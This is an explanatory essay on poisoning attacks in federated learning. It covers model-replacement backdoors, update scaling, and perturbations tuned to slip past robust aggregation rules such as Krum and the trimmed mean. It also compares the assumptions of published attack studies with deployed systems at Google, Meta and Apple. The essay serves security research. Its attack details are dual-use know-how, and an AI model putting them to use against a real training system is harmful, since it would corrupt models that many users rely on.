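# Do findings from federated learning poisoning research hold for deployed systems?

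## What is federated learning, and how can it be poisoned?

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stays with the many devices or organisations that hold it. The usual example is a phone keyboard that guesses the next word. Its model improves by learning from what people really type, but that includes passwords and private messages, and few people would want a company to collect it all. In federated learning, each phone trains the model on its own text and sends back only the resulting change to the model. A central computer combines the changes from many phones and distributes the improved version. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method and its name. The paper called the participating devices clients and the central computer the server, and these terms are still in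 use.

Keeping data with the clients protects privacy, but the server cannot see the data behind a client's changes to the model, so it cannot easily check whether the client trained honestly. In a poisoning attack, a dishonest client exploits this by deliberately contributing changes that corrupt the shared model.

### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. The server selects some of the available clients; a phone typically makes itself available only when it is idle, charging and on wi-fi. The selected clients download the current model's parameters, a long list of numbers. Each client then trains the model on its own data, adjusting the parameters to reduce the model's errors on that data. It sends the server an update, which is the new parameters minus the ones it received. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the shared model and starts the next round.

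In symbols, let $\theta^t$ be the parameters of the shared model at the start of round $t$, $S_t$ the set of clients that the server selected, $d_k$ the number of training examples on client $k$, and $\Delta_k^t$ that client's update. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, write the next version of the model (in slightly different letters) as

$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t + \eta \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{d_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} d_j}\,\Delta_k^t .$$

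The fraction is client $k$'s share of all the examples in the round, so a client with twice the data counts twice as much. The server's learning rate, $\eta$, scales the whole step. With $\eta = 1$, the new model is exactly the weighted average of the models the clients trained, or the plain average if all clients hold equal amounts of data. This procedure is called federated averaging, or FedAvg. Phones compute quickly but upload slowly, so FedAvg lets each client take many training steps before sending an update. McMahan and colleagues found that this cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with sending an update after every step.

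Nearly every argument about poisoning involves three quantities: the total number of clients $N$, the number $n$ that the server selects in each round, and the percentage $M$ of all $N$ clients that the attacker controls. Under random selection, a round contains $nM/100$ malicious clients on average. For example, if an attacker controls 0.1% of a million phones and the server selects 1,000 phones per round, the attacker has 1,000 phones, but a round includes only one of them on average, and about 37% of rounds include none. If there are instead 50 clients that all take part in every round and $M = 20$, every round includes 10 malicious clients.

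Those two cases correspond roughly to the two main forms of federated learning. Cross-device training uses consumer devices, as in the keyboard example. Cross-silo training joins organisations, such as hospitals that want a shared model for reading scans but may not exchange patient records. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) puts the typical cross-silo population at 2 to 100 clients and the cross-device population at up to ten billion; *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) allows for hundreds of organisations in cross-silo training. A hospital usually takes part in every round ($n = N$), and the server knows which hospital it is dealing with. A phone will probably take part at most once in training a given model, and the server cannot select it individually. Avent and colleagues note that an attacker who controls a single client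 may be insignificant among phones but have enormous influence among organisations.

### What attackers corrupt, and what they want

An attacker can interfere at two points. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training examples, and the client's unmodified software computes the update from them. Someone who types the same nonsense phrase into a phone a hundred times a day is poisoning the data, even if unintentionally. Researchers often simulate data poisoning by flipping labels, so that in a set of handwritten digits every 0 is labeled "9", every 1 is labeled "8", and so on. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the update directly. Someone who has broken into the phone can replace the app's training code and send whatever numbers they like.

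A model poisoner can send any update a data poisoner could, since poisoned data always ends up as some update, but the reverse is not obviously true. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. If part of a model computes the larger of two numbers, the gradient there (the quantity that tells training which way to adjust, and by how much) is always 0 or 1, whatever the data. A forged update can contain 1,000 instead, which no choice of training examples could produce. Avent and colleagues conjectured that model poisoning is provably stronger but knew of no formal result. Model poisoning is also harder to carry out, because breaking into a device is harder than feeding it bad data.

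Attackers also differ in their aims. An untargeted attack is meant to make the model worse in general, for example by degrading everyone's keyboard suggestions. Researchers also call this a Byzantine attack, after the distributed computing term for a machine that may send any message, through malice or malfunction. A backdoor attack is meant to cause one chosen error without changing the model's other behavior. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the keyboard works normally until someone types "my favorite restaurant is", and then suggests the restaurant the attacker picked. Some backdoors need a trigger that the attacker adds, such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture. Others respond to a naturally occurring feature, such as a car's color, so that a classifier mistakes green cars for birds but handles other cars correctly.

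Sun and colleagues call untargeted attacks easier to detect than backdoors because overall accuracy falls, but Shejwalkar and colleagues disagree when the drop is small. A company whose model has lost a few percentage points of accuracy has no unpoisoned copy to compare it with, and may well conclude that the model can't do any better. The two aims can also overlap. An attack that ruins the model for all but a small group of users fits either description.

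### Ten clients and one number

Suppose the model has a single parameter and ten clients hold equal amounts of data. Nine honest clients each send an update of +1, and the tenth sends −1000. The average is $(9 - 1000)/10 = -99.1$, so the tenth client has moved the model about a hundred times as far as the honest clients would have, in the opposite direction.

The attacker could have made the average equal any other value $U$ by sending $10U - 9$. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if the server combines updates by a weighted sum, a single malicious client that knows the other updates can make the result any vector it chooses, whatever the weights, as long as every client's weight is non-zero.

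An attacker can use the same arithmetic to insert a backdoor. The attacker trains a private copy of the model that contains the backdoor, takes the difference between that copy and the shared model, and multiplies it by ten before sending it. Averaging then divides it by ten. Late in training, the honest updates are small, so the shared model ends up close to the attacker's copy, even though the attacker never saw the other updates.

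Norm bounding limits the size of each update. An update's length (or norm) is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The server sets a limit $\tau$ and multiplies any longer update by $\tau$ divided by its length, which shrinks the update but preserves its direction. With a limit of 1, the attacker's −1000 becomes −1 and the average is $(9 - 1)/10 = 0.8$. More generally, if $f$ of the $n$ selected clients are malicious, they can shift a plain average of bounded updates by at most $2\tau f/n$ in one round, which is 0.2 here. The server does not need to identify the attacker, but the attack still shifts the average somewhat and can do so again in the next round.

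*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed the trimmed mean, which handles each parameter separately. The server sorts the values that the clients sent for that parameter, drops the same fixed share from the top and bottom, and averages the rest. Dropping one value at each end removes the −1000 and one of the +1s, leaving an average of 1. Choosing how much to drop is difficult. In the version that Shejwalkar and colleagues describe, the server drops as many values from each end as there are malicious clients in the round, but an actual server would have to guess that number.

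Multi-Krum compares whole updates. It extends Krum, by Blanchard and colleagues, which scores each update by summing its squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours, where $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ the number of attackers. With ten clients and one attacker, the score uses seven neighbours, and each honest update scores 0 while the attacker's scores about seven million. Krum keeps the update with the lowest score. Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates, which again gives 1. The score counts only near neighbours because two attackers could otherwise cooperate. One could send an enormous update to move the centre of all the updates far away, and the other could send exactly that centre and be selected. Krum's guarantee requires $2f + 2 < n$, so the attackers must be a minority. Practitioners have long preferred Multi-Krum because it performs better,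 but Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, appear to have given the first proof that it is robust.

### Honest clients that look dishonest

The nine honest clients in the example agree perfectly, which real clients never do. One person's text is not representative of everyone's, and some people type far more than others. Clients are also available at different times. McMahan and colleagues point out that speakers of American and British English will tend to plug in their phones at different times. These differences are called heterogeneity, and they cause problems for every defence described so far. For instance, the attacker in the example could be replaced by an honest user who writes in a way few others do and whose update is +10.

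| Rule | Nine send +1, an attacker sends −1000 | Nine send +1, an unusual honest client sends +10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −99.1 | 1.9 |
| Norm bounding, limit 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean, one dropped at each end | 1 | 1 |
| Multi-Krum, five updates kept | 1 | 1 |

In the right-hand column, all three defences give the same result as if the tenth person had sent +1 like everyone else. They respond to an update's size and its distance from the others, whether or not it is malicious.

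Heterogeneity also weakens the theoretical guarantees. Blanchard and colleagues' proof assumes that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution, which is close to the opposite of heterogeneity. Bareilles and colleagues measure an aggregation rule by the worst-case ratio of its squared error, meaning the squared distance between its output and the honest average, to the spread of the honest updates around that average. With $f$ attackers among $n$ clients, no rule can guarantee a ratio below $f/(n-2f)$, which is 1/8 for one attacker in ten. Because the guarantee is a multiple of the spread, the error it permits grows as honest clients diverge, even if the rule and the number of attackers stay the same.

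How an experimenter divides the data among clients can also change results, even without an attacker. McMahan and colleagues trained an image network on handwritten digits split among 100 simulated clients. One FedAvg configuration reached 99% accuracy in 20 rounds when the images were shuffled, but needed 229 when most clients held only two kinds of digit. On Shakespeare's plays, with each speaking role as a client, the effect was reversed, and the same settings took 41 rounds on the natural, uneven split and 192 on the shuffled one. They guessed that this was largely because a few roles had a lot of text.

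### What privacy protections do to the defences

An update can reveal something about the data used to compute it, so some systems add secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. In a common design, pairs of clients agree on secret random numbers. One client adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it, so the numbers cancel in the sum. The server can still compute the average, but it can't use trimmed mean or Multi-Krum in their ordinary form, because they require sorting or comparing individual updates. Phones can apply norm bounding themselves, but a phone under an attacker's control can skip the step. To enforce the limit, the server would need a cryptographic proof that each hidden update is within it, and in 2019 Sun and colleagues still regarded doing this efficiently as an open research problem.

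Differential privacy is designed to protect clients' data, but it can also help against poisoning. A training procedure is differentially private if adding or removing one client's data barely changes the probability of ending up with any particular model. The usual method clips every update to a maximum length, as in norm bounding, then adds random noise from a bell curve to the average. Clipping limits how far one client can move the result, and the noise masks a movement of that size. The guarantee covers malicious clients too, although it weakens fast as the attacker gains more of them. Noise also damages the model, and *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) reports that settings strong enough to stop its backdoor also substantially reduced ordinary accuracy. Sun and colleagues therefore tried a "weak" form, with too little noise for a serious privacy guarantee but possibly enough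 to disrupt an attack.

### The question of transfer

Blanchard and colleagues' theorem about averaging assumes an attacker who knows every other client's update and can send numbers of any size. To keep the model from ever converging, the attacker must also take part round after round. A phone among millions doesn't see the other phones' updates, and the server may clip the phone's update and never select it again. The theorem is true, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that one malicious phone can wreck a keyboard model.

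In this way, a study can be correct under its assumptions but misleading about a system where they don't hold. A conclusion transfers if it remains true under the deployed system's conditions. Avent and colleagues recognized this problem in 2019 and asked researchers to explain which aspects of the real setting a simulation captures and which it leaves out. Shejwalkar and colleagues later argued that most research on untargeted poisoning had assumed values of $N$, $n$ and $M$ that deployed systems do not have. Whether they are right depends on what the attack studies assumed and how many of those studies' findings hold when the values change.

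## What did the attack studies claim, and what did they assume?

The earliest of these claims was about training across many machines in general, before federated learning became the usual example. Blanchard and colleagues pointed to an image classifier that Google had reportedly trained on 16,000 processors. In a system that large, some machine will eventually crash or miscalculate. The conference version of their paper, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), lists software bugs and biased local data as causes of failure alongside deliberate attack. Later studies applied the claim to federated learning and assumed an attacker that was weaker in some respects but still strong in others.

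### One client against any weighted average

Suppose the server combines updates as $\sum_i \lambda_i \Delta_i$, where $\lambda_i$ is the weight of client $i$. If client $n$ is malicious and wants the result to be $U$, it sends

$$\Delta_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Bigl(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\lambda_i\Delta_i\Bigr).$$

The sum inside the brackets cancels everyone else's contribution, and dividing by $\lambda_n$ undoes the attacker's own small weight. The attacker can compute the sum only if it knows every other update. The proof holds for any number of clients, though an attacker whose weight is one millionth has to send numbers about a million times as large.

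### Model replacement

The backdoor in the ten-client example was a small case of model replacement, the attack that *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* introduced. This attacker cannot see the other updates and wants the next shared model to be $X$, the private copy that contains the backdoor. If the selected clients hold equal amounts of data, setting $\theta^{t+1}=X$ in the FedAvg formula and solving for the attacker's update $\Delta_a^t$ gives

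$$\Delta_a^t = \frac{n}{\eta}\,(X-\theta^t) - \sum_{k\neq a}\Delta_k^t .$$

This is Blanchard and colleagues' formula again, and the attacker still can't compute the last term. But late in training the honest updates mostly reflect quirks of individual clients' data and tend to cancel, so the attacker drops that term and sends $\frac{n}{\eta}(X-\theta^t)$. The multiplier $n/\eta$ is the scaling factor. (The paper writes it with $N$ in place of $n$, because its server divides by the total number of clients and uses a different learning rate to match. In both of its main experiments the factor was about 100.)

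To use the attack, someone must control a client that the server selects and know the scaling factor at least roughly. Selection also gives the attacker the current model. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* suggests that an attacker who doesn't know the factor can raise it round by round and check whether the backdoor has appeared, but this requires being selected several times. In a word-prediction test, smaller factors still gave high backdoor accuracy, and larger ones did not break the model. Timing also matters, because backdoors inserted in the very early rounds faded quickly under large updates from honest clients. If the server screens out unusual updates, the attacker must also know the screening test. The paper's attacker trains with an added penalty for failing that test.

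The experiments used two tasks. One was image classification on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, divided among 100 clients with 10 selected per round. The other was next-word prediction on the posts of 83,293 Reddit users, each treated as a client, with 100 selected per round. When one attacker took part in one round, backdoor accuracy rose immediately to almost 100% and then gradually declined, and the main task lost no accuracy.

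However, the experimenters placed the attacker in that round themselves. They also gave photographs with the backdoor feature, such as green cars, only to the attacker. They report that the attack still succeeds when other participants have such photographs, but that the backdoor does not last as long.

A second set of experiments varied the share of clients that the attacker controlled. On the Reddit task, controlling 0.01% of users, or about eight people, was enough for a mean backdoor accuracy of 50% over 100 rounds. Together, those eight would be selected about once in that time on average, so the result depends heavily on the backdoor lasting after a single success. On the photographs, an attacker with 1% of clients did as well as a data poisoner with 20%. Data poisoning also needed far more users on the Reddit task, though the paper is inconsistent about how many would match the eight.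 Its introduction gives 400, while its results give 2.5%, or about 2,080.

In the paper, when the server clipped updates and added noise, the backdoor remained effective if the attacker controlled at least 5% of the participants. That is 5% of the 1,000 clients in a single round, not of the whole population, so the attacker needed at least 50 malicious clients at once. An attacker with 0.01% of the population would expect to have one client in a round of that size about every ten rounds.

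The paper also sets an explicitly low bar for success. It counts an attack as successful if the model has high backdoor accuracy in even one round. The stated reason is that a security hole is dangerous even if attackers can't exploit it every time. This standard is reasonable for showing that a vulnerability exists, but it doesn't establish how often an attacker could exploit it.

### A lone attacker among ten

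*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) studied one attacker with the narrower goal of making the shared model mistake a particular picture of a sandal for a sneaker. Its main experiments used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, split evenly at random among ten clients who all took part in every round. The attacker trained towards the wrong label and multiplied the resulting update by ten. After three rounds, the shared model classified the sandal as a sneaker with high confidence, and it still learned to classify other pictures well. Data poisoning failed completely in the same setup, even when the attacker's training set contained 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal.

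The simple version of the attack was easy to detect. Bhagoji and colleagues gave the server two checks that ordinary federated learning lacks. The server tested the model's accuracy with only one client's update added, and it measured how far that update was from the others. The simple attack never came within ten percentage points of the required accuracy. The researchers then changed the attacker's objective to reward ordinary accuracy and closeness to the honest clients' average update from the previous round, and the attack passed the accuracy check in 10 of 15 rounds. Another version alternated between planting the error and disguising the update, and it escaped detection in almost every round.

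That version also worked against Krum, which selected the attacker's update in 26 of 40 rounds. It did not work against the coordinate-wise median, a rule that takes the middle value for each parameter. The basic attack worked against the median even when the attacker did not multiply the update, and the model gave the wrong label with a confidence near 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds.

This attacker is "highly constrained", as the paper puts it, in that it controls a single client and cannot see the others' current updates. But one client in ten is $M = 10$, and this client takes part in every round, so it can work out the honest clients' previous updates by comparing successive versions of the model. When Bhagoji and colleagues moved to 100 clients with ten selected per round, the error was still present at the end of training but not after every round, because many rounds included only honest clients.

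The two backdoor papers criticised each other on these points. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* objected that Bhagoji and colleagues' attacker has to participate in every round to keep the error in place, and that the method fails on large networks. Bhagoji and colleagues, who called model replacement concurrent work, had described it as ineffective before the model has converged. Their 100-client experiment somewhat weakens the objection about participating in every round, and the fading of early backdoors supports their objection to model replacement.

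### Hiding within the normal spread

Robust aggregation rules are designed to detect updates that stand out. In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) asked how far a group of attackers could shift every parameter without standing out. They assumed that the honest values for each parameter follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and used that distribution to calculate the answer.

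In their example, 24 of 50 clients are malicious. A majority is 26, so the attackers need two honest clients whose values lie further above the mean than their own. Two is 4% of 50, and 4% of a bell curve lies more than 1.75 standard deviations above its mean, so all 24 attackers report $\mu + 1.75\sigma$. If two honest values lie beyond that point, the attackers' value becomes the median, and a trimmed mean that averages the values nearest the median will include it.

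Krum fails for a related reason. An honest update has thousands of parameters, and some are always far from the mean by chance. If the parameters vary independently, a forged update that is one standard deviation from the mean in every parameter is, on average, no further from an honest update than two honest updates are from each other. The forged copies are also identical, so the distance between them is zero, which lowers their Krum scores further. Baruch and colleagues also defeated Bulyan, a rule that uses Krum repeatedly to choose a set of updates and then takes a trimmed mean of that set.

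They tested the attack with 51 clients, up to 12 of them malicious. On CIFAR-10, they made 20% of the clients malicious and shifted each parameter by one standard deviation. The unattacked model was 59.6% accurate, and the attack cut that accuracy by the following proportions:

| Aggregation rule | Relative loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% |
| Bulyan | 52% |
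| Krum | 66% |

Plain averaging, which has no defence, worked best. If a fifth of the clients shift their updates by one standard deviation, the average moves by only 0.2 standard deviations, whereas Krum may adopt a forged update in full. Baruch and colleagues still did not recommend plain averaging, because simpler attacks defeat it and the attacker could reserve one client for such an attack. Averaging also resisted backdoors better. With 12 malicious clients and a much smaller shift, the model misclassified more than 80% of CIFAR-10 pictures containing the attacker's pattern under each of the three defences, compared with 7.3% under averaging.

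The attack did real damage in the experiments, but the argument about the median does not fully account for it. The worked example has only 26 honest clients, and 4% of 26 is about one client, when the argument needs two. With 12 malicious clients out of 51, the paper's formula allows a shift of about 0.6 standard deviations, but the experiment on handwritten digits used 1.5.

Baruch and colleagues said explicitly that they were studying distributed training, not federated learning. They assumed that every client's data comes from the same distribution, which lets the attackers estimate $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from their own clients alone. That estimate would be worse among phones with very different users, and a lone attacker in a round would have only one sample. But heterogeneity could also help the attacker, because a malicious update is harder to detect when honest updates are more spread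 out. The researchers gave this wider spread as the reason the attack did more damage on CIFAR-10 than on the easier task of recognising digits.

### Fitting the attack to the defence

The attack in *A Little Is Enough* sends the same forged update whatever aggregation rule the server uses. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) instead treated the attack as an optimisation problem and applied it to four robust aggregation methods. They also adapted two defences from data poisoning research. One worked well in some cases, but neither was reliable enough for them to consider the problem solved.

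As Shejwalkar and colleagues describe the attack, the attacker first averages the honest updates it has, which may be only those its own clients would have sent without the attack. It then pushes every parameter by the same amount, $\gamma$, in the direction opposite to the sign of that parameter's average, and looks for a $\gamma$ that does damage but still gets past the server's rule. If the honest average for two parameters is $(1, 0.01)$, the malicious direction is $(-1, -1)$, even though the honest updates barely change the second parameter.

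In 2021 Shejwalkar and Houmansadr made two improvements. Their attacker starts from the honest average and adds a perturbation, in a direction chosen to suit the data instead of a fixed pattern of signs. It also searches for the largest $\gamma$ that the server's rule will let through, where the earlier method settled for a smaller one. Shejwalkar and colleagues write the general goal as

$$\max_{\Delta'} \;\bigl\lVert\, \bar{\Delta} - A(\Delta',\dots,\Delta',\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_h) \,\bigr\rVert ,$$

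where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average of the $h$ honest updates available to the attacker, $A$ is the server's aggregation rule, and $\Delta'$ is the forged update, which every malicious client in the round sends. The attacker wants the server's result to land as far as possible from where the honest clients would have taken it.

To solve this well, the attacker needs to know $A$, so that it can test candidate updates privately before sending one. It also needs a good estimate of the honest updates. An attacker with ten clients in a round can make that estimate from ten datasets instead of one, and can send ten copies of the resulting update instead of one.

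### The assumptions side by side

The table's entries for Fang and colleagues and for Shejwalkar and Houmansadr are the ranges that Shejwalkar and colleagues report for earlier untargeted work as a group.

| Study | Clients ($N$) | Selected per round ($n$) | Malicious clients ($M$) | Attacker's knowledge | Attacker's participation | Data | Aggregation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanchard and colleagues | Any number | All | One client | Every update and the server's rule | Every round | None (a proof) | Any weighted sum |
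| *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, images | 100 | 10 | One client, or a varied share | Current model, scaling factor | One chosen round, or random selection | CIFAR-10 | Average |
| *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, text | 83,293 | 100 | One client, or a varied share (0.01% for 50% backdoor accuracy) | Current model, scaling factor | One chosen round, or random selection | Reddit posts | Average |
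| Bhagoji and colleagues, small | 10 | 10 | 10% | Current and past models, own data | Every round | Fashion-MNIST, US census records | Average, Krum, median |
| Bhagoji and colleagues, larger | 100 | 10 | 1% | Current and past models, own data | Random selection | Fashion-MNIST | Average |
| Baruch and colleagues | 51 | 51 | Mostly 20–24% | Data of the malicious clients | Every round | Handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 | Average, trimmed mean, Krum, Bulyan |
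| Fang and colleagues; Shejwalkar and Houmansadr | 50–100 | All | Up to 25% | Server's rule, available honest updates | Every round | 50–1,000 examples per client on average | Robust rules |

According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, research on untargeted attacks, including work on defences, usually uses 50 to 100 clients, all selected in every round, with 20 to 50% of them malicious. This describes the usual setup fairly but leaves out some results with smaller shares of attackers. Baruch and colleagues, for example, also tested 5% against Krum and still cut accuracy by a third. The summary does not cover backdoor research, such as the Reddit experiment, which had about a thousand times as many clients and a far smaller share of attackers.

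The untargeted studies therefore combine the population of a cross-silo system with attackers who can forge updates at will. In a system of fifty hospitals or banks, $M = 20$ would mean that an attacker had taken over the training software at ten of them. For a keyboard app with a billion users, it would mean taking over 200 million phones, which Shejwalkar and colleagues doubt anyone could do.

### The case for assuming the worst

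Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute these choices mainly to a wish to analyse the worst case, and there is a good argument for doing so. Everything a weak attacker can do, a strong attacker can do too. If $W$ is the set of attacks open to the weak attacker and $S$ the set open to the strong one, then $W \subseteq S$, and

$$\max_{a \in W} \text{damage}(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in S} \text{damage}(a).$$

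Blanchard and colleagues' definition of resilience allows malicious updates to be any vectors, including ones that depend on the honest updates. An aggregation rule that meets this definition therefore limits the damage from broken hardware, flipped labels and carefully optimised malicious updates, and its designer does not have to predict which will occur.

It is difficult to predict what attackers will do. A defence designed for attackers who send enormous updates would have missed the small shifts in *A Little Is Enough*. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* assumes the attacker knows the server's detection method, in line with the principle in cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Defenders who rely on secrecy, or on a low estimate of $M$, may not find out they were wrong until after an attack.

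Most of the experiments in the table, however, test attacks, and a successful attack shows that equally strong or stronger attackers can succeed, but not that weaker ones can. If an attack succeeds when one client in a thousand is malicious, an attacker with more clients can repeat it. If it succeeds with 12 malicious clients out of 51, the result is only an upper limit on what weaker attackers might achieve with the same method, and they may achieve far less. So although a defence that works in the worst case can be reassuring about a deployed system, an attack that works in the worst case is not in itself a reason for alarm.

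A defence's guarantee also depends on assumptions about the honest clients, and if these fail, it doesn't cover even weak attackers. Krum's proof requires the honest updates to be close to the true gradient, the direction in which the model would ideally move. By the formula in Blanchard and colleagues, with one attacker among ten clients, their typical (root-mean-square) distance from the gradient must be less than about 21% of its length. With 12 attackers among 51 clients, as in Baruch and colleagues' experiments, the limit falls to about 4%. Larger batches of training data bring honest updates closer together, but the gradient shrinks as the model approaches its best state, so the condition becomes harder to meet late in training.

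## How do deployed systems differ from the simulations?

The untargeted attack studies mostly simulated 50 to 100 clients that all trained in every round. Google and Meta report that a model in the systems they run on consumers' phones learns from millions of clients, most of which take part a few times or never. The published designs of these systems also include limits, checks and tests that most of the simulations left out. Some of these safeguards do little against a phone that an attacker controls, because the phone is supposed to enforce them.

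### Systems on consumers' phones

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) described the system behind Google's Android keyboard, Gboard, and several other applications. About ten million phones were active in it each day. A phone had to be idle, charging and on wi-fi, with a recent version of Android and at least 2 GB of memory. Tens of thousands of phones might check in during a given period, and the server typically picked a few hundred. It invited 30% more than it needed, because 6 to 10% dropped out, and it ignored the slowest. One next-word model trained for 3,000 rounds over five days and learned from 1.5 million users, which is consistent with about 500 phones per round, each taking part once.

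Google's rounds later became much larger. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty keyboard models, each trained for one language and country. The estimated populations ranged from 0.8 million phones for Portuguese in Portugal to 16.6 million for Portuguese in Brazil. Google cannot count them exactly because phones come and go. Each round combined updates from at least 6,500 phones, and training lasted between 430 and 3,600 rounds.

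Gboard has about a billion installations, but none of these models trains on all of them. An attacker would need a million phones to control 0.1% of a billion, but only about 830 to control 0.1% of those that train the Portuguese model. One company's systems can therefore include both very large and fairly small targets.

*Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes Meta's system, which does not train in rounds, and reports tests on nearly 100 million Android phones. A phone sends its update whenever it finishes, another phone takes its place, and the server changes the model each time enough updates have arrived. The experiments usually required 100 updates and sometimes 1,000 or more, with up to about 2,600 phones training at once. The eligibility rules match Google's. Each phone has four minutes to train, and its update counts for less if the shared model has changed many times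 in the meantime.

Apple first built its system to evaluate and tune machine learning features on its devices and added federated learning later, according to Paulik, Seigel and colleagues (2021) in *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization*. Huba and colleagues describe Apple's client selection as passive and probabilistic, whereas Google's and Meta's servers actively choose clients. If each phone makes the random draw itself, a compromised phone could rig the draw so that it is selected every time.

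Google has since moved some of the training off the phones. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones upload encrypted training data and Google's servers compute the updates inside protected hardware.

| | Google, 2019 | Meta, 2021 | Google, 2023 | Google, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | About 10 million phones a day, all applications | Nearly 100 million phones | 0.8–16.6 million phones per model | 17.8 million and 11.8 million uploads for two models |
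| Clients per change to the model | A few hundred | Usually 100 | At least 6,500 | 6,500 |
| Rounds | 3,000 for one model | None | 430–3,600 | 3,000 for one model |
| What a client sends | Update | Update | Update | Encrypted training data |
| Limit on repeat participation | Server suggests when to reconnect | Phone tracks its own history | Timer on the phone | Server's schedule |
| Clipping and noise | Optional | Left to future work | Clipping on the phone, noise on the server | Both on the server |

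### Getting into a round

In the 2023 figures for American English, the server selected at least 6,500 phones per round from about 13 million, so each phone had on average about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being selected. Over 2,800 rounds, the average phone took part about 1.4 times, and no phone that followed the rules took part more than seven times.

Suppose an attacker controls 1,300 of those 13 million phones, or 0.01%. About half of the rounds would include at least one of them, usually only one among 6,500 clients. Baruch and colleagues simulated 12 malicious clients out of 51. If the server limits the length of each update and averages them, those 12 clients can shift the result about 1,500 times as far in one round as one client out of 6,500 can.

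Rare selection especially hinders attacks that need the same client to be picked several rounds in a row. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, give the example of a server that picks a tenth of its clients at random each round. A given client has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being picked five rounds in a row. They also point out that some attacks take extra computing time or require the attacker to wait for honest clients' updates. Either could make a malicious phone miss the deadline.

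These calculations assume the server selects uniformly, but Google's older system did not. The 2026 paper by Daly and colleagues gives figures for a Japanese keyboard model that Google trained on phones over 38 days. Of the 35.5 million phones available at some point, only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received any work from the server, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it. Phones that were available more often, or when few others were, were more likely to be chosen.

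An attacker could exploit this by keeping phones plugged in and connected all day. If the attacker's phones contributed as often as the average contributing phone, their share of the updates would be about four times their share of the available phones. *Applied Federated Learning* (2022), on Meta's work, lists low device participation among the main problems of production training. Low participation would also increase the attacker's share of the updates, because the attacker's phones could still take part.

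Google's rule against repeat participation has a similar weakness. The rule is meant to protect privacy, because a model can reveal more about a person whose phone contributes many times. After taking part, a phone waits between two and six days, depending on the model being trained, before it can take part again. But the timer runs on the phone, so an attacker who had replaced the phone's software could ignore it. Phones also take part anonymously, so it may be hard for the server to recognise one that has returned early.

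### Clipping adopted for privacy

In 2021 Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote that plain averaging was the only aggregation rule that federated learning applications used in practice. By 2023 this was no longer true of Gboard, because Google required differential privacy for every new neural language model in the keyboard, and differential privacy requires clipping, also called norm bounding. Google adopted norm bounding on a large scale to protect users' data, and any protection against poisoning was a side benefit.

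For the British English model, Xu and colleagues had the system estimate the median length of the phones' updates, then set the maximum length at 5. Roughly half of the honest updates were therefore at or above the limit before clipping, so a malicious update of the maximum length would not look unusual. Each phone also counted equally in the average, regardless of how much text it held, so an attacker could not increase a phone's weight by producing more fake text.

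The server then added random noise. Its standard deviation in any one direction was at least about seven times the maximum length of an update, so the noise would hide the effect of a single clipped update. An attacker with phones in many rounds could do better. Google's training algorithm, DP-FTRL, correlates the noise across rounds so that much of it eventually cancels, which makes the model more accurate. If the attacker's updates all point in the same direction, their effects add up while the noise grows more slowly.

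The larger difficulty is that the phone clips the update in the same software that computes it. Xu and colleagues state that their privacy guarantee protects "well-behaved clients", meaning those that follow the algorithm, and that a misbehaving client cannot weaken it for the others. This is enough for privacy, but it does not limit what an attacker can do to the model, because a phone with altered software can skip the clipping.

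A server that receives each update separately could measure it and clip it again, although Xu and colleagues don't describe such a check. For two models, they added secure aggregation, so the server could access only sums of updates. The cryptographic arithmetic limits the size of each number a phone can send, but the range must be large enough to hold the total from thousands of phones, so a malicious phone could send much larger numbers than an honest one.

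Even if every phone obeyed the limit, the formal guarantees would rule out little. Under differential privacy with parameter $\varepsilon$, adding or removing one client can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a tiny allowance for exceptions. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports values of $\varepsilon$ between 0.994 and 13.69 for more than thirty Gboard models, which correspond to factors of about 2.7 and 880,000. If an attacker has ten phones, even the strongest of these guarantees weakens to a factor of about 20,000. These are worst-case bounds, and real attacks may achieve much less, so experiments are needed to measure how well clipping stops them in practice.

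### Checking the phone

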